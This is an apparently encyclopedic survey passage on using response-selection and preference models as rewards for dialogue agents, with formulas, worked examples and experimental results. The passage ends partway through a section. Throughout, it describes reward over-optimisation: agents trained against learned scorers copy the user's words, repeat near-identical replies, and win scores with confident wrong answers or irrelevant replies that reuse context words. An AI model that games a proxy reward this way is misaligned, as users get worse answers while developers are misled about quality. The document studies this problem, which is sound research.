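# Response-selection and preference models as rewards for dialogue agents, and over-optimisation against a learned scorer

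## How a learned score becomes a training signal for a dialogue agent

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a customer-service chatbot or ChatGPT. Current agents are language models, which are neural networks that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. That alone does not make them good at conversation, so developers train them further. In one common method, the agent writes a reply to the conversation so far (the context), a second model (the scorer) gives that reply a number, and training makes replies with high numbers more likely.

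Two kinds of scorer have been important for dialogue. A response-selection model learns to pick, from a set of candidates, the reply that actually followed a given context. A preference model, which many papers call a reward model, learns from people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Both scores are proxies for the quality of a reply, so an agent that trains against one for long enough can end up producing bad replies that score well. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

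### Why conversation has no ready-made reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward, and the reward is usually something a person can write down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Some dialogue systems come close to this. *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* (Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a restaurant system whose reward was 20 points for a successful conversation, minus one for each turn. Open-ended conversation has no such reward because the user has no stated goal. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) identifies the lack of a well-defined measure of success as a main challenge for reinforcement learning in this setting.

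Rewarding an agent for coming close to the reply a person gave in a recorded conversation can penalise good replies, because most contexts allow many of them. An agent asked its age, for example, may properly answer 23, 27 or 40. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe et al., 2016) gives the example of a friend who suggests seeing a movie. The recorded reply declines and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both are sensible, but they share no words, so the model's reply scores zero on BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the word sequences two texts have in common.

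To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from a corpus of technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and paired each with five replies. Volunteers rated how well each reply fitted its context, from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between these ratings and BLEU-4, the usual version of the metric, was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For ROUGE, a similar metric from text summarisation, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.05. The volunteers agreed well with one another, and when the researchers split them into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets.

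A hundred replies per dataset is a small sample, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might raise the BLEU-4 figures. But the test was lenient in one respect, because the five replies to each context included a random line from elsewhere in the data and a reply written by a human, which any useful metric should be able to tell apart.

*On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) argues that word overlap cannot handle, among other things, the vast space of acceptable replies, and favours a test in which a model has to pick the true next utterance from a list. A model that can do this has learned something about which replies fit which contexts. It can be used as a reward because it gives a score to any reply, including one that nobody has written before.

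### The agent as a policy, and the training loop

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a dialogue agent, the situation is the context, x, and the action is the whole reply, y, so the policy gives the probability π(y | x) of reply y in context x. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes the model's parameters, θ, which are the numbers that determine these probabilities. The reference policy, π_ref, is the agent before this training.

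One round of training goes as follows:

1. The procedure draws a context from a dataset.
2. The policy samples a reply to it.
3. The scorer reads context and reply and returns a number, r(x, y).
4. An optimiser changes the parameters slightly, so that replies with high scores become more probable and replies with low scores less so.

Training repeats this step over many batches of contexts, and the current policy generates new replies for each batch. In the usual set-up, an episode consists of one context and one reply, with no further turns, and the scorer gives a single score for the whole reply.

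The aim is to raise the average score, J(θ), over the contexts in the dataset and the replies that the policy gives to them. Nobody can compute this average exactly, since the possible replies are far too many to list. The method known as policy gradient gets round the difficulty with an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applied to J, it gives

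∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where E is the average over sampled contexts and replies. In words: for each sampled reply, find the direction in which to move the parameters so that this reply becomes more probable, and move in that direction in proportion to the score. A batch of samples is enough to estimate the average. In practice the optimiser first subtracts a baseline, such as the average score of other replies to the same context. This leaves the expected direction unchanged and makes the estimate much less noisy, and it also means that the optimiser favours a reply only if it scores better than the policy's usual standard.

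Suppose that the agent has only two replies, A and B, and that a single parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the probability p of giving A. The gradient of the expected score is then p(1 − p) times the score of A minus the score of B. If A scores one point more than B, the gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Learning slows as p approaches 1, but the gradient stays positive, so with enough training nearly all the probability goes to the higher-scoring reply, however small its lead.

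The formula uses only the scorer's numerical output, so if the scorer overrates B by mistake, the update is the same as if B were really better. Proximal Policy Optimization, the method behind much of the early work on language models, limits how much any single update can change the policy, and developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. These safeguards restrain how far the policy moves without giving the optimiser any more information about which replies are good.

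### Best-of-n sampling

A score can also improve replies without changing the agent's parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the agent writes n replies to the same context and the system keeps the one the scorer rates highest. With n = 1, this is the reference policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat best-of-n and reinforcement learning as the two typical ways of optimising a learned score, and over-optimisation can occur with either.

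Best-of-n is simple and hard to get wrong, but the agent must generate n candidates for every reply. Developers can move this extra computation to training by fine-tuning the agent on the winning replies, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. Best-of-n is useful for research because n alone controls the pressure on the scorer, and there is no learning algorithm whose quirks might confound the result.

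### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To compare degrees of optimisation one needs a measure of how different the new policy is from the reference policy. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], averaged over replies y from the new policy π

The divergence of the new policy from the old one is the average, over replies the new policy gives, of the logarithm of each reply's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if the two policies are identical.

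Suppose again that the reference policy gives each of two replies a probability of 0.5, and that training moves the split to 90/10. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. A 100/0 split would give a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum when the reference policy has two equally likely replies. Divergence can be much larger when training makes a reply common that was rare under the reference policy. An agent that always gave a reply with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy would have a divergence of 13.8 nats.

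Best-of-n has a divergence as well, since "sample n and keep the best" is itself a way of assigning probabilities to replies. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 4.55 nats at n = 256. It follows from a short argument. Rank all the replies that the reference policy might give by their score, and let u be a reply's place in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere in between. For the best of n samples, the probability density at u is n·u^(n−1), and this is also the ratio of new to old probability there. The average of its logarithm is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

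The argument assumes that no two samples are identical, which can be false. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although much of the literature had treated it as the exact value. In their counterexample, there are two equally likely replies, one better than the other, so best-of-n gives the better reply with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4 the true divergence is about 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 256 the true divergence is still only about 0.69, while the formula gives 4.55. The formula is accurate when each reply is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. This is a fair assumption for replies of a paragraph or more, but not when the context makes a simple "yes" or "no" very likely.

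Because of the logarithm in the formula, the KL divergence of best-of-n grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence in their experiments for a comparable gain, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the score, which increases the divergence without improving the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little divergence. Within one method, KL divergence gives clear and consistent trends.

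### Proxy reward and true quality

The proxy reward is the score that the policy learns to raise. The true reward would measure exactly what the developer wants, which is good replies, but no one has such a measure. Human ratings come closer to it than a scorer does, but they are expensive, and an experiment on over-optimisation needs a great many of them. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large preference model in place of human judges and trained smaller scorers on its labels. A measure that stands in for true quality in this way is called a gold reward.

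Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This can happen mildly or severely when a dialogue agent is trained against a learned scorer. In the mild case, the proxy reward rises faster than true quality, so it overstates the agent's improvement, although the agent is still improving. In the severe case, true quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "over-optimisation" only for the severe case, which it calls an extreme form of Goodhart's law. A developer should keep training in the mild case but stop before it becomes severe.

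### From hand-written rewards to preference models

The first attempt to train a fully neural chatbot by reinforcement learning used a reward that its designers wrote by hand. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, began from a familiar defect. A model that learns to imitate recorded replies drifts towards "I don't know", because that reply is common and fits almost any context. They wrote down what they thought a good turn should have and turned each property into a formula:

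| Property | How the reward measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering | How improbable a language model finds eight stock dull replies as the next turn | 0.25 |
| New information | How little the turn resembles the same speaker's previous turn | 0.25 |
| Coherence | How well the turn and the preceding conversation predict each other | 0.5 |

Two copies of the agent then talked to each other for up to five turns, and policy-gradient training increased the total reward. Human judges compared the new agent's conversations with those of the model before this training, and preferred the new agent's in 72 per cent of cases and the old one's in 12 per cent. Their preferences hardly differed on single replies (40 per cent against 36), which is consistent with a reward designed to account for later turns. The new agent's BLEU score was slightly lower (1.28 against 1.44), so choosing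 between the two by word overlap would have favoured the old agent, despite the judges' preference for the new one's conversations.

The reward still missed some repetition. It penalised speakers for turns that resembled their own previous one, but some conversations settled into a longer cycle in which the two agents kept asking and telling each other their names and ages. The penalty did not apply because each speaker's consecutive turns were different. Li and colleagues attributed the cycles to the short stretch of history that the model considered, and their results do not show that training learned to exploit the gap in the penalty. The cycles do show how easily a formula can miss a fault that any reader would notice. Li and colleagues concluded that no reward defined by hand can cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the reward would come from people.

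Among the learned scorers that followed, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues list a classifier that distinguishes human from machine dialogue and a model that predicts paid judges' ratings, with a correlation of 0.40. Their own scorer needed no judges. They trained it on human conversations in which they had replaced some replies with random lines from other conversations, counting +1 for each real reply and −1 for each random one. This method closely resembles response selection, which also has the advantage of free labels.

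Preference models have a different origin. Lambert traces them to experiments in 2017 in which people compared short clips of an agent playing Atari games and a model learned to predict their choices. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, then to summarising, following instructions and general dialogue. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard procedure in 2022, in which developers train a model to imitate example answers, train a preference model, and then use reinforcement learning to improve the first model's answers as scored by the preference model. ChatGPT used the same methods with small changes in how OpenAI collected the data. Developers have since added training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Most conversation has no answer to check, so developers still rely heavily on preference training for it.

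## What response-selection and preference scores measure

The training loop uses only the number the scorer outputs, so the agent's behaviour depends on what that number measures. A response-selection model and a preference model can share an architecture and, in the simplest case, a loss function, but they are trained on different labels, so their scores measure different things.

### How a response-selection model learns

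A response-selection model takes a context x and a candidate reply y and returns a score s(x, y). It is trained on recorded conversations, which supply the real reply to each context. The wrong replies are usually random negatives, which are replies picked at random from other conversations in the same data.

Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, describe a cheap way to do this, which they used for a Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails. Training takes K emails at a time, together with their K real replies. For each email, its own reply is the right answer and the other K − 1 replies are the negatives. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

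P(y_i is the real reply to x_i) = exp s(x_i, y_i) / Σ_j exp s(x_i, y_j)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the K emails. Suppose the real reply scores 2 and two negatives score 0 and −1. The real reply then has a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the real reply scored 0 and the negatives scored 2 and −1, the probability would be 0.11 and the loss 2.17. Training reduces the loss by raising the real reply's score relative to the others.

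*Poly-encoders* (Humeau, Shuster and colleagues, 2019) compares the two main ways to compute the score. A bi-encoder encodes the context and the reply separately, each as a list of numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two lists. A cross-encoder processes the two texts together, so every word of the reply can interact with every word of the context. In one test, the model had to pick the real reply from 20 candidates in ConvAI2, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters. The bi-encoder was right 81.7 per cent of the time and the cross-encoder 84.8 per cent. The gap was smaller on technical-support chats with 100 candidates, where the bi-encoder was right 66.8 per cent of the time and the cross-encoder 67.4 per cent.

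The bi-encoder is faster when a system picks from a fixed list of replies, because the whole list can be encoded in advance. This matters less for a reward, since the agent's replies can't be encoded before it writes them. The bi-encoder also takes less compute to train with many negatives. Humeau and colleagues used up to 511 negatives per context for the bi-encoder on ConvAI2, and no more than 19 for the cross-encoder.

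### The ideal score under random negatives

In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), van den Oord, Li and Vinyals worked out what a model would compute if it minimised this loss perfectly. To apply their result to dialogue, let p(y | x) be the probability that people give reply y in context x, and let p(y) be the frequency of y across all the conversations in the data.

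The model faces K candidates, of which one came from p(y | x) and the rest from p(y). If candidate i is the real reply, the probability of this particular set is p(y_i | x) multiplied by p(y_l) for every other candidate l. Bayes' rule divides that product by the sum of the corresponding products for all the candidates. After cancelling what they have in common, one gets

P(i is real) = [ p(y_i | x) / p(y_i) ] / Σ_j [ p(y_j | x) / p(y_j) ]

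This has the same form as the softmax, with the ratio in place of exp s. The loss is therefore lowest when

s(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + c(x)

where c(x) is any amount that is the same for all replies to the context. The number of negatives does not appear in the result. In practice more of them do help a model get closer to the ideal: Humeau and colleagues' bi-encoder rose from 81.0 to 83.3 per cent on ConvAI2 validation data as they went from 31 negatives to 511.

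The log ratio is known as pointwise mutual information, and *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) notes that a popular method of learning word meanings approximates the same quantity. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that one cannot recover the ratio itself from a trained model because of the unknown constant. The constant does not affect the ranking of replies to one context, and in reinforcement learning a separate baseline for each context removes it.

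A response-selection score depends on where the negative examples come from. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) gives the general form, in which the ideal score depends on the ratio of a candidate's probability among the positives to its probability among the negatives. If a developer uses machine-written replies as negatives instead of random ones, the scorer learns a different quantity, even though the loss function is the same.

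An example with invented probabilities shows what random negatives reward. Suppose that one context in a million is the question "Can I take ibuprofen while I'm on warfarin?" (Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the combination can cause dangerous bleeding.)

| Reply | Probability after this question | Probability across all contexts | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, ibuprofen with warfarin raises your risk of bleeding." | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 13.8 |
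| "I'm not sure." | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 1.4 |
| "Yes, ibuprofen is fine with warfarin." | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000,000,000 | 13.8 |
| "No." | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1.6 |

A language model that imitated these conversations would produce "I'm not sure" 20 times as often as the specific warning in the first row. The response-selection score ranks the warning far higher because it is a million times as common here as elsewhere, while "I'm not sure" is only four times as common.

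Henderson and colleagues saw this effect in their email system, whose scorer favoured long, specific replies over short, generic ones. They attributed this to common replies appearing more often as negatives. For an email asking whether the recipient had managed to print a document, the system's suggestions included "It's printed" and "I have printed it", which users were less likely to choose than a plain yes or no. To correct this, they added a multiple of log p(y), estimated with a language model, back to the score. With a multiple of exactly one, the ideal score would be log p(y | x), the log probability of the reply given the email. They tuned the multiple in experiments with live users.

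The same bias is useful for a chatbot that says "I don't know" to everything. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) made such a chatbot favour replies with a high ratio of p(y | x) to p(y). On Twitter conversations, one version of the method more than doubled the ratio of distinct words to total words generated. But subtracting log p(y) also penalises fluent sentences, because they are more probable than garbled ones. Another version tended to choose ungrammatical replies until the researchers limited the penalty to the first few words. The ratio can also be high when both probabilities are tiny, and a small error in either then has a large effect.

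### Why truth and usefulness count only indirectly

Bayes' rule gives a second way to write the ratio:

p(y | x) / p(y) = p(x | y) / p(x)

For a given context, p(x) is fixed, so the reply with the highest ideal score is the one with the highest p(x | y), the reply that makes the context most probable. The ideal score is high to the extent that someone who saw only the reply could correctly guess what came before it.

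Li, Galley and colleagues used this identity to rerank replies with a second model that predicts the message from the reply. *Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2018) used log p(x | y) as a reward for a dialogue agent, alongside rewards from models trained with random negatives. Under ideal training, the two kinds of reward rank the replies to a context identically.

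Since p(x | y) cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/p(x), which is a million in the ibuprofen table. Any reply that follows only context x reaches this maximum, however rarely people give it. The true warning and the dangerous falsehood therefore have the same score, although people give the warning a hundred times as often. The plain "No." is also true, but it scores far below the falsehood because it follows thousands of other questions.

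Truth raises a response-selection score when it helps identify the context. After a question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" scores higher than "Sydney" because "Sydney" is also the answer to many other questions. Usefulness and tact affect the score in the same way. A kind answer to bad news scores well if its wording is typical of replies to that news and rare elsewhere. Repeating the user's question would also identify the context very well, so an agent trained on such a score can learn to copy the context.

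The score still has some value, since an irrelevant reply is usually a bad one. Zhang, Lan and colleagues justified their rewards with a small check on 300 messages and machine replies, which three annotators rated from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the similarity of each message and reply by comparing the average meaning of their words. Similarity was about 66 per cent for the best replies and 62 per cent for the next best, but 60 per cent both for replies rated 3 and for those rated 1, which were ungrammatical or illogical. It therefore helped a little in identifying very good replies but hardly distinguished mediocre replies from terrible ones.

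### Replies written to fool the scorer

A real scorer only approximates the ideal one, and training with random negatives does little to make the approximation close. A random reply is usually about something else, so a model can reject it by checking whether it shares a topic or a few words with the context. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) tested whether scorers had learned more than this.

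DailyDialog++ is a dataset built from everyday English conversations. Each of its roughly 19,000 contexts has five relevant replies, and 11,429 of them also have five irrelevant replies that annotators wrote as traps. The annotators had to reuse words from the context, or closely related ones, in a reply that made no sense there. In one conversation, a speaker boasts that 30 push-ups a minute is a piece of cake, and the other doubts it. "Watch me do it" is a relevant reply, while "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" is a trap. Other annotators then checked the traps and removed or rewrote any that could pass as real answers.

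The best scorer on random negatives was DEB, which the team built on Google's language model BERT and trained on 727 million pairs of contexts and replies from the discussion site Reddit, then on DailyDialog++. It separated relevant replies from random ones with 88 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 67 per cent when the written traps replaced the random replies. It recognised most of the relevant replies but rejected only 45.6 per cent of the traps. The Reddit training had raised accuracy from 73 to 84 per cent on random negatives, but only from 58 to 60 per cent on the traps.

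The scorers were also only partly sensitive to word order. DEB accepted 88 per cent of the relevant replies in their original order and 60 per cent with the words reversed. Another BERT-based scorer, which pools the words without modelling their order, accepted 94 per cent of the original replies and 80 per cent of the reversed ones.

A sentence about cake and the gym is probably more common in a conversation about push-ups than in a random one, so even an ideal scorer might rate it above the average random reply. But the scorer should rate it well below "Watch me do it", and a threshold that lets through half the traps is of little use as a test of relevance. The reversed sentences appear in the training data neither as real replies nor as random negatives, so the data doesn't determine their score.

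DEB's scores were still informative about ordinary machine-written replies. They had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of replies from five dialogue systems. Adding traps for 100 contexts to the training data raised the share of traps DEB rejected to 71 per cent. Training on the full set raised its accuracy on traps to 93 per cent without reducing its accuracy on random negatives. *Pneg* (2022) reports that training on traps written by a language model, which are much cheaper than human-written ones, improves response selection. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that even in newer models, word overlap can distort measures of similarity based on the model's internal representations.

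### Preference models

A preference model learns a score r(x, y) that accounts for judges' choices between two replies to the same context. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952:

P(judges prefer y₁ to y₂ in context x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ]))

Suppose one reply scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives the first reply an 82 per cent chance of being chosen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. It is 0.20 if the judge chose the first reply and 1.70 if the judge chose the second.

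The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability and loss as any other pair that differs by 1.5, so the comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers must either fix the zero point by convention or use the scores only to compare replies. The zero point can also vary between contexts, because every comparison is between replies to the same context, so a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 1.

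The difference between two replies' scores measures how reliably judges prefer one to the other, but does not directly measure how much better it is. If 80 per cent of judges prefer reply A to reply B, the best-fitting difference is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake might win 99 per cent of comparisons, for a difference of 4.6. Adding a warning that could prevent a serious injury, but that many judges overlook, might win 60 per cent, for a difference of 0.4. An agent trained on this score would therefore get a much larger increase in reward for correcting the spelling than for adding the warning.

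The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that a single score per reply is enough to predict how often one reply will be preferred to another. If A beats B and B beats C, each 80 per cent of the time, then under the model A must beat C 94 per cent of the time. Real judges may not be this consistent, especially if they want different things, and fitting the model then produces the scores that best match their choices overall.

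A preference model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It processes the context and reply together, like a cross-encoder. When a response-selection model has only one negative, its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the real reply as the preferred one. The two scorers differ in who or what chose the winning reply and in which losing reply it was compared with.

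The model therefore has to infer the judges' reasons from their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma", who had already left office. The preferred answer correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa, but it is much longer and advises the user to check the latest sources. From this comparison alone, a preference model could learn to reward accuracy, length or caution. Finding out which of these mattered takes many comparisons in which they do not all favour the same answer.

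### Rankers trained on votes and reply counts

Some scorers fall between the two types because they use people's reactions but get them free from recorded conversations. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a set of rankers called DialogRPT on 133 million pairs of replies from Reddit. Around 88 million pairs have labels based on three kinds of user reaction: upvotes minus downvotes, the number of direct replies a comment received, and the length of the longest discussion below it. Each of the other pairs contains a human reply and a random or machine-written one.

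Raw counts are a poor guide to quality because a dull comment in a busy forum can get more votes than a good one in a quiet forum, and early comments get more attention than late ones. The team therefore compared only replies to the same context, posted within an hour of each other, with a minimum gap between their counts. The loss is the same as for a preference model.

On new pairs, the rankers picked the reply with more votes 68 per cent of the time and the one with more direct answers 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The team also ranked replies by how probable they made the context, which is the quantity an ideal response-selection model measures. This was right 56 per cent of the time for votes and 57 per cent for direct answers. Choosing the longer reply was right 60 per cent of the time for direct answers. Among replies that people really gave to a context, how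 well a reply identifies the context only weakly predicts how readers will respond to it.

The vote ranker had the opposite weakness. It distinguished a real reply from a random one only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Both replies in each of its training pairs were real replies to the same context, so training did not require it to recognise relevance.

A DialogRPT model trained to tell real replies from random ones picked the real reply 84 per cent of the time. When the alternative was a reply from the language model DialoGPT, it picked the human reply only 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The scorer had learned to detect only relevance, and DialoGPT's replies were relevant enough to score well. Human judges also compared 1,000 pairs of machine replies. A combination of the three reaction rankers agreed with the judges 63 per cent of the time,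 and multiplying its score by that of a model trained to recognise human replies raised agreement to 79 per cent.

| | Response-selection model | Vote and reply-count ranker | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Which candidate really followed the context | Which of two real replies drew more reaction | Which of two replies judges chose |
| Blind spots | Truth, usefulness and tact, unless they help to mark out the context | Relevance, and any merit that readers do not reward | Faults that judges miss, and how much a difference matters |
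| Text unlike the training data | Often accepts irrelevant replies that reuse the context's words; can rate machine replies above human ones | Near chance on random replies; weak on machine replies unless combined with another scorer | Comparisons settle the score only for replies like those the judges saw |

### Wrong target and estimation error

A scorer can mislead an agent in two ways. It can have the wrong target, meaning that it accurately measures something other than what the developer wants, so even an ideal version would rank a bad reply above a good one. It can also make an estimation error, meaning that it misjudges the quantity it learned to predict.

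Suppose a user asks when a tax return is due. One reply confidently gives the wrong date, and another gives the right date but sounds less certain. If the judges do not look up the date and prefer the confident reply, a preference model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the wrong date higher. More comparisons from the same judges would not correct this, because the error is in the judgments the model is trained to predict.

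If the judges do look up the date and reject the wrong answer, the preference model may still score it higher, because confident replies won most of the comparisons in its training data and it never learned to detect wrong dates. More comparisons in which judges reject confident but wrong replies could correct this estimation error. The reply and its score are the same in both cases, so the only way to tell which failure has occurred is to show the reply to the judges and see whether they agree with the score.

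A scorer can have the wrong target and also make estimation errors, and it is not always clear which is at work. *Proto* (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a chatbot that asked what the user had been doing lately and got the answer "play tennis". A response-selection model chose from five candidate replies, and it preferred a dictionary-style definition of tennis to a remark that tennis is a great sport to play with friends. This looks like a wrong target, because a definition of tennis is easy to match to a conversation about tennis, even though hardly anyone would say it to a tennis player. But it could also be an estimation error, if the scorer overvalued the repeated word.

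Developers usually judge a scorer by its held-out accuracy, the share of examples kept out of training that it gets right. The held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels, so this accuracy cannot reveal that the scorer was trained on the wrong target. If a preference model has learned its judges' mistakes, for example, repeating them counts as correct.

Held-out accuracy measures estimation error only as an average over replies like those in the training data. Suppose a scorer badly overrates one type of reply, which makes up one in 10,000 replies from the reference policy. The error changes held-out accuracy by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. But an agent trained against the scorer can learn to give that type of reply every time, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 9.2 nats.

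Measurements on real scorers show how little the headline figure can reveal. *Viola* (2021) describes a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition that generated several candidate replies at each turn and used a response-selection model to choose among them. The team tested versions of this model on ConvAI2, with random negatives, and on the chatbot's own candidates, which annotators had labelled good or bad:

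| Scorer | Accuracy on ConvAI2 (%) | Accuracy on the chatbot's own candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 54.9 |
| Trained on ConvAI2 | 66.5 | 58.2 |
| Trained further, with replies to other contexts as negatives | 70.3 | 59.1 |
| Trained further, with bad candidates for the same context as negatives | 68.2 | 69.5 |

The original scorer was far better than guessing on ConvAI2, but only about three points better than guessing on the replies it had to choose between. A team that went by ConvAI2 accuracy would also have picked the wrong version to deploy. Rankings reverse in a similar way on DailyDialog++, where DEB beat RUBER-Large, an older type of scorer, by 88 to 82 per cent on random negatives, but scored 67 per cent to RUBER-Large's 69 on wrong replies written to mislead the scorer.

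Testing a scorer on fresh replies from the agent, as the *Viola* team did, is a better guide to its estimation error on the kind of replies it has to score. The result holds only for the agent as it was when it wrote those replies, because further training will change what it writes. Checking whether the scorer learned the wrong target requires labels from someone who knows more than the original judges or has more time. *Viola*'s annotators, for example, assumed that every candidate was factually correct, so a scorer could match their labels perfectly and still choose false replies.

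## Experiments that trained dialogue agents on response-selection scores

Researchers first used response-selection scores as rewards to stop chatbots giving dull replies such as "I don't know", and the early results were encouraging. In 2022, however, a team trained a stronger chatbot against six learned scores until its behaviour stopped changing, and it copied the conversation or gave nearly the same reply to everyone.

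### Rewarding replies that match the message

Zhang and colleagues traced dull replies to the objective of imitation learning. An agent that learns by imitation minimises a KL divergence averaged over the replies that people gave. This divergence becomes very large if the agent almost never gives a reply that people do give. A reply that people never give increases the divergence only indirectly, by taking probability away from replies that people do give. On data from Weibo, a Chinese social network, only 0.4 per cent of an imitation-trained agent's replies matched a recorded reply to the same post. Counting replies that were close in meaning raised the figure to 14 per cent.

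The team therefore wanted a reward that would be low for replies the agent favours but people would not give. Nobody knows how likely people are to give an arbitrary reply, so the team used a matching score as a stand-in. They pretrained two matching models, one that encodes the post and the reply separately and one, MatchPyramid, that compares them word by word. For each post, the models learned to rank the real reply above five replies drawn at random from other posts. The team then used policy-gradient training to raise the scores of replies from an agent already trained by imitation. The reward included no KL penalty.

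Annotators graded the replies from 1 to 5. Grades 4 and 5 meant that a reply was fluent and strongly related to the post.

| Agent | Weibo: mean grade | Weibo: grade 4 or 5 (%) | Film subtitles: mean grade | Film subtitles: grade 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.78 | 36.4 | 2.75 | 28.2 |
| Rewarded by the separate-encoding model | 3.21 | 55.2 | 3.11 | 47.2 |
| Rewarded by MatchPyramid | 3.11 | 52.4 | 3.08 | 44.5 |
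| Rewarded by a fixed model that predicts the post from the reply | 3.20 | 54.2 | 3.12 | 47.4 |
| Rewarded by such a model, trained jointly with the agent | 3.30 | 58.8 | 3.20 | 50.9 |

Both matching models clearly improved on imitation, but neither beat the older reward in the fourth row by more than a hundredth of a grade. The best agent used no random negatives. The automatic measures moved in the same direction. On Weibo, the separate-encoding reward raised the proportion of distinct word pairs in the agent's output from 5.0 to 5.9 per cent, while BLEU hardly changed (2.89 to 2.92).

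Annotators saw the gain, but they mainly graded how closely a reply related to its post, which is also what the scorer measures. They did not grade truth or usefulness. There were also small signs of trouble. On the subtitles, the share of ungrammatical or illogical replies rose from 3.6 per cent under imitation to 7.3 per cent under the separate-encoding reward. In response to a post about a dunk by the basketball player Dwyane Wade, the MatchPyramid agent wrote "Wade, Wade, Wade". The team knew that copying was a weakness of similarity scores. When they compared similarity with human grades, they left out replies identical to the post, since these would have perfect similarity and probably poor grades.

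### Rewarding coherence over many turns

*Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2022) addresses the mistakes that accumulate when a chatbot trained on conversations between people has to build on its own earlier replies. The team fine-tuned BART, a 2019 language model, on conversations about Wikipedia topics. A classifier then classified 93.3 per cent of its tenth-turn replies as coherent when the preceding turns were written by people, and 21.9 per cent when the agent had been talking to itself.

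This classifier is a relative of the response-selection model rather than an example of one. It learned from human annotations to detect replies that contradict the conversation so far. As a reward it works in the same way. Cui and colleagues combined it with a KL penalty:

reward = f(x, y) − 0.2 × Σ log( π(token) / π_ref(token) )

Here f is the classifier's score for "coherent", and the sum runs over the tokens of the reply.

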